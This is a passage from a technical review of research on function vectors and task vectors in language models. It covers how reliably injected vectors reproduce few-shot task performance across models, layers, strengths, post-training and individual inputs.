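Much of the evidence for task vectors concerns the first token of an answer. For longer answers, researchers have to choose whether to inject the vector once or at every new token. In their tests on ordinary sentences, Todd and colleagues added the function vector again at each token the model generated, and Yanaka and Yamamoto did the same for longer answers about negation. Tikhonov and colleagues injected only once, at the arrow, in their tests on the large set of tasks.

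One injection can be enough for a whole sentence. Given "The novel explores the complexities of human relationships in a dystopian future", Llama 3 8B answered with the vector for French translation:

> Ce livre explore les complexités des relations humaines dans un futur dystopique.

The only real difference from its answer with demonstrations was "ce livre" (this book) in place of "le roman" (the novel). The vector probably didn't have to specify the entire sentence, because once the answer has begun in French with the right subject, the text so far makes a French translation the natural way to continue. A record with arbitrary keys has no such continuation, and "city" had a probability of zero after the colour.

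Repeating the injection causes another problem if it replaces the hidden state. In the car example, the model had to write "Vancouver" in two pieces, "V" and "ancouver". It finished the word correctly without injection, but none of the states from the demonstration's record worked when injected at "V". Replacing the hidden state there removes the information about which piece the model has just written. Adding a vector would keep this information, but at a high strength it could still disrupt a word that the model would have completed correctly.

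To study longer answers, Yang and colleagues trained a vector on questions that offer a choice between an immediate reward and an option that is better in the long term. They wanted the vector to make the model favour the immediate reward. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 10 for how well they reflected that preference, and answers with the trained vector scored higher than those with demonstrations or either kind of extracted vector. One vector can therefore influence an answer of many words. However, it pushes the whole answer in the same direction, as a vector for positive sentiment does, so the experiment doesn't test whether one vector can make a model carry out different operations one after another.

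## How reliably does the method work across models?

Function vectors and hidden-state task vectors work well in some models and barely at all in others, even on simple tasks such as naming capitals. Da Silva and colleagues made the largest comparison and concluded that neither kind generalizes reliably. Nadaf later got much better results with mean-difference vectors, but used prompts and scoring that made success easier.

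### The 36-model study

Da Silva and colleagues tested 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Their 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation in both directions between English and each of French, Spanish, German and Italian. They injected each vector at a single layer on zero-shot prompts and tried every layer.

For function vectors, they also tried eight numbers of attention heads, from 2 to 1,024, and eight injection strengths, from 0.5 to 64. They report separate results for settings close to the 2023 defaults, with a strength of 1 and either 2 or 16 heads (2 or 64 in models with more than 14 billion weights). A model's score on a task is its best accuracy over these settings, divided by its accuracy with five demonstrations. The table gives the percentage of model–task pairs that reached each level:

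| Kind of vector | At least 50% of few-shot accuracy | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Hidden-state task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

At default settings, function vectors recovered 90% of few-shot accuracy in a fifth of the pairs. The search raised that share to about half, but the vectors still recovered less than 50% of few-shot accuracy in 24% of the pairs.

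The search also makes function vectors look better than hidden-state task vectors, whose only tunable setting is the layer. Without a search over heads and strengths, 35% of pairs reached the 90% level with hidden-state task vectors, compared with 20% with function vectors. However, the two sets of models differed slightly because software changes prevented the researchers from testing hidden-state task vectors in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, and function vectors did especially badly in the largest Gemma 2 model.

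Even these figures probably overstate the method's reliability. In a model with 32 layers and 1,024 heads, the full search covers 2,048 settings (32 × 8 × 8). The score is the best result among them on the same 50 word pairs, so some vectors could have passed the 90% level by chance.

The 2023 results came from only a few models, and GPT-J, which Todd and colleagues studied most closely, is unusually easy to steer. On the capitals task, function vectors worked in GPT-J over a wide range of layers, strengths and numbers of heads. Hidden-state task vectors did reasonably well on every task in GPT-J but failed on many of the same tasks in Qwen2 7B.

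### Layer, strength and direction of translation

The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models didn't respond at any layer. Hidden-state task vectors often scored well at their best layer but poorly on average over all layers, so choosing the wrong layer greatly reduces accuracy. They were more reliable in larger models, and all seven models with at least 13 billion weights responded reasonably well to them.

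The strength matters for function vectors because the sum of a few heads' outputs can be small compared with the hidden state it is added to. A strength of 1 was enough in some models, but others needed a different value, and the best value also varied somewhat between tasks. A user with labelled examples for the task can search for a good layer and strength, but having to search weakens the claim that one simple recipe works in language models generally.

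Translation out of English was the most consistent weakness of function vectors. The vectors worked poorly in many models and needed 64 or 128 heads to perform best, whereas translation into English worked with fewer. One possible reason is that a vector for translation into English has less to specify, since the query is a foreign word and these models write English by default. A vector for translation out of English must also indicate the target language, and Laiyk and colleagues found that a translation vector can promote words in many languages at once.

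### Do a few heads suffice?

Todd and colleagues built GPT-J's function vectors from ten of its 448 attention heads. For the capitals task, Da Silva and colleagues found that two heads were nearly enough. But in Mistral 7B v0.3, the function vector for the same task had no useful effect when built from fewer than 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. The search covered strengths up to 64, so the smaller sets of heads didn't fail just because their vectors were too short.

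This is good evidence against the claim that a few heads carry the capitals task in Mistral, if the causal ranking identifies the right heads. If it placed the most important heads around 100th, a vector would need more than 100 heads to include them, even if a dozen well-chosen heads would have worked. Pham and colleagues showed that a different ranking can produce a much better set of the same size. Testing small sets chosen by several methods in Mistral would help show whether the ranking is poor or the task depends on many heads.

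The heads with large causal effects also differed more between tasks in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J, where the same few heads affected every task. Using one set of heads for all tasks would therefore suit Llama less well. A vector that includes half of all heads also differs much less from a plain average of hidden states.

Da Silva and colleagues looked for model properties that might explain the differences, such as the number of layers and heads, vocabulary size, attention type and context length, but found no clear pattern. Models from different developers also differ in training data and methods, which makes it hard to isolate a cause by comparing finished models.

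### Post-training

Function vectors worked better on average in post-trained models than in the corresponding base models, especially when the base model responded poorly or the vector included many heads. Hidden-state task vectors mostly worked worse in post-trained models, or no better. Scores for both kinds of vector are relative to the same few-shot accuracy, so a change in that accuracy can't explain why they moved in opposite directions.

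Da Silva and colleagues suggest that post-training gives models more distributed access to information. That could explain why larger sets of heads help, but not why hidden-state task vectors get worse, because a hidden state already includes the outputs of all heads up to its layer. Perhaps replacing the hidden state erases something that a post-trained model needs at the last token, while adding a vector preserves it. Adding a hidden-state vector, or replacing the hidden state with one that includes the function vector, would test this.

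Nadaf found that added vectors work better in instruction-tuned models than in base models. With vectors added, instruction tuning raised average accuracy by 21 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, 9 in Gemma 2 9B and 7 in Mistral 7B. In Llama, tuning raised accuracy without vectors by only about 6 points on zero-shot prompts and 8 points with five demonstrations, so the gain with vectors wasn't just due to the model getting better at the tasks.

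### A more favourable result

Injection improved average accuracy in all six models Nadaf tested, by 25 to 41 percentage points depending on the model. It lowered a task's average accuracy in at most 1% of cases.

Nadaf doesn't report the share of few-shot accuracy recovered, but the published tables contain the necessary numbers. Injection reached at least 90% of five-demonstration accuracy in 56 of the 72 model–task pairs, or 78%, and equalled or exceeded it in 41 of them, or 57%. The corresponding shares for function vectors after the full search in the 36-model study were 52% and 28%. But the two studies differed in almost every respect:

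| | Da Silva and colleagues | Nadaf |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | Sum of head outputs, or one hidden state | Difference between average hidden states |
| Models | 36, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights | 6, with 7 to 9 billion weights |
| Tasks | 11, including eight translation tasks | 12, including one translation task |
| Test prompt | Query in the 2023 format | Query in wording that specifies the task |
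| Correct if | The most likely next token is right | The answer appears within a few tokens |
| Settings | Best over layers and, for function vectors, strengths and numbers of heads | Best layer and strength for each wording |

The choice of models may explain less of the gap than it seems to, because Da Silva and colleagues also tested function vectors on five of Nadaf's six models. Comparing results on only those five would show how much the other models lowered the average. A less thorough search for good settings can't explain the gap, at least for function vectors, because their 36-model study tried more settings than Nadaf did.

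The results probably depend heavily on the prompts. Translation out of English was the weak spot in the 36-model study, but it was among Nadaf's most successful tasks, with 80 to 91% accuracy for English to Spanish. A prompt such as "The Spanish word for X is" already specifies the language, and the models got 56 to 64% right without any injection.

The few-shot scores used for comparison may also be too low. Base Mistral named only 18% of capitals correctly after five demonstrations, and its instruction-tuned version only 10%. A model with 7 billion weights is unlikely to know so few, so the prompts probably failed to elicit many correct answers or the scoring failed to count them. The vectors beat these baselines with accuracies of just 24% and 27%. Testing both kinds of vector with the same prompts and scoring would show whether mean-difference vectors are more reliable.

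### The model's existing ability

Accuracy with injection and accuracy without it are correlated across tasks, with coefficients of 0.72 to 0.87. Nadaf concludes from this that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has rather than teaching it new ones.

This conclusion is plausible, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it looks. If injection had no effect, accuracy would be the same with and without it, and the correlation would be 1. Part of the observed correlation therefore comes from queries that the model answers correctly with or without injection.

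Accuracy without injection can also badly understate a model's ability. Base Mistral gave the right antonym for 2% of queries without injection, 74% with the vector and 68% with five demonstrations. Base Llama's accuracy on capitals rose from 8% to 67% with the vector. The models had already learned many of these antonyms and capitals but didn't produce them from the zero-shot prompt.

Few-shot accuracy is a better measure of ability than zero-shot accuracy. In Nadaf's tables, it correlates with accuracy after injection at about 0.92 in base Llama and 0.94 in base Mistral, compared with the 0.87 that Nadaf reports for zero-shot accuracy in both models. So a vector mostly succeeds where demonstrations succeed, as we would expect if both activate the same abilities. One exception is capitalization, where base Llama got 86% of words right after five demonstrations but only 41% with the vector.

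One of the largest differences between models was on hypernyms, where the model has to name the category an object belongs to. Accuracy after injection was 8.5% in base Llama and 90.2% in base Gemma. Prompting with five demonstrations instead gave almost the same scores, 9% and 92%, so the vector worked about as well as few-shot prompting in both models.

Llama's low scores may not reflect missing knowledge, since it can surely identify what kind of thing a dog is. One of the eight wordings gave 40% accuracy after injection and the others gave 0 to 14%, so Llama may often have produced a reasonable category in words that didn't count as correct.

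### Function vectors and in-context vectors

An earlier comparison found that the best kind of vector depends on the task. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) tested function vectors against the in-context vectors that Liu, Xing and Zou introduced in 2023. An in-context vector comes from the differences between a model's activations on paired texts, such as a rude sentence and a polite version. Researchers add it at every layer and every token, but add a function vector at a single layer.

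The comparison between function vectors and in-context vectors mainly used Llama 2 7B Chat. Function vectors did better on all four word tasks (antonyms, synonyms, capitals and capitalization). In-context vectors did better at making text less toxic and at answering negative reviews with positive text. The table gives some of the scores; those for toxicity come from the base version of Llama 2 7B.

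| Task | No injection | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalization | 28.8% | 97.1% | 66.5% |
| Positive sentiment | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |
| Non-toxic text | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |

The function vector worsened the results on both of the last two tasks, but the in-context vectors used for those tasks badly damaged the text. Some outputs were mostly line breaks and repeated answer labels, and a toxicity classifier can count such output as a success because nothing in it is offensive. Brumley and colleagues excluded the most repetitive outputs from scoring. They also tried another format for the example pairs, which kept the text more fluent but somewhat reduced the effect. With that format, the in-context vector for capitalization scored only 25.9%, below the score without injection, so the performance of in-context vectors also depends on how they are made.

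The comparison favored in-context vectors because the researchers searched for the best strength and number of examples only for them. When they varied the strength of function vectors, the model's output became incoherent, but the later 36-model study found that changing the strength helped in many models. The usual layer, a third of the way through the model, was also a poor choice for sentiment and toxicity. Moving the function vector to the middle of the model improved average performance on these two tasks by about 10%, and adding it at two middle layers improved it by up to 21%. Adding the vector at several layers reduced accuracy on the word tasks.

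Function vectors worked best on tasks where the 20 most important heads had a large combined causal effect. Brumley and colleagues suggest that a few heads carry the information for word tasks but not for broader changes in style. The link between causal effect and performance partly follows from the method, because the function vector is made from the same average outputs that the causal test uses. Measuring the combined effect before injection could still be useful, since a low value would be a sign that a function vector is unlikely to work.

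### Single inputs pushed the wrong way

Injecting a vector can raise a model's average accuracy and still turn some correct answers into wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 45 of 100 plurals right, and a vector corrects 50 of its mistakes but spoils 6 answers that were right. Accuracy rises to 89% despite the 6 new mistakes. Nadaf found that injection almost never lowers a task's average accuracy, but this doesn't show that it rarely harms individual answers.

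The evidence on single inputs comes from steering behaviour rather than tasks. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 sets of questions about an assistant's personality and attitudes, each with one answer that shows a certain behaviour and one that doesn't. They computed mean-difference vectors from 250 questions per set and tested them on 500 others in Llama 2 7B Chat. For each question, they measured the gap between the logits of the two answers,

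$$m(x) = \mathrm{logit}(y^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y^-)$$

where $y^+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour. If $m(x)$ is lower with the vector than without it, the injection pushed that question the wrong way.

This happened for about a third of all questions, although the average effect was positive. The share ranged from 3 to 50% across sets. Many of these shifts in preference would be too small to change the answer, so injection could have spoiled a much smaller share of answers.

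Reliability depended more on the behaviour than on how the researchers wrote the prompts for making the vector. A vector was more reliable if the differences it averaged pointed in similar directions, and if the activations for the two answers separated clearly along it. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025, online 2026), extends this work with the same model. Braun attributes the unreliability to using a single straight direction for behaviours that the model may represent in a more complicated way.

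Braun and colleagues expect their results to carry over to function vectors but didn't test this. Similar failures are plausible for Nadaf's vectors because they are also differences between averages. But tasks such as forming plurals have clear right answers and large average gains, so the share of harmed inputs could be much smaller than for attitudes. Researchers could measure this share for any task by counting the right answers that become wrong after injection, using the runs they already do to measure accuracy.

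### Models that remain untested

All 36 models that Da Silva and colleagues studied are dense, meaning that every token passes through all the weights of every layer. None is newer than 2024. The study could include only models with public weights, because adding vectors requires access to the activations, so its results don't cover the proprietary models that most people use.

Later work uses somewhat newer models. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) studies antonyms, capitals and other word tasks in models including OLMo 2 32B and Gemma 3 27B, both from 2025. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) extends the method to models that process images as well as text. These studies do not cover models with hundreds of billions of weights, including the large open-weight models of 2026.

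They also leave out mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks. An injected vector could change which blocks process a token, which can't happen in a dense model. This change might help the vector trigger the right computation, or make its effect less predictable.

Most tests inject a vector just before a short answer, so they may not show how well the method works on models that write out their reasoning first. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) applied function vectors to a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that had learned to track a changing state step by step. Vectors from demonstration prompts transferred poorly to the text in which the model recorded its steps, so the researchers built new vectors from 1,024 examples of that text, using the average outputs of five attention heads. This was one small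 model with special training, so it is unclear whether vectors from demonstrations would also transfer poorly to the reasoning of larger models.
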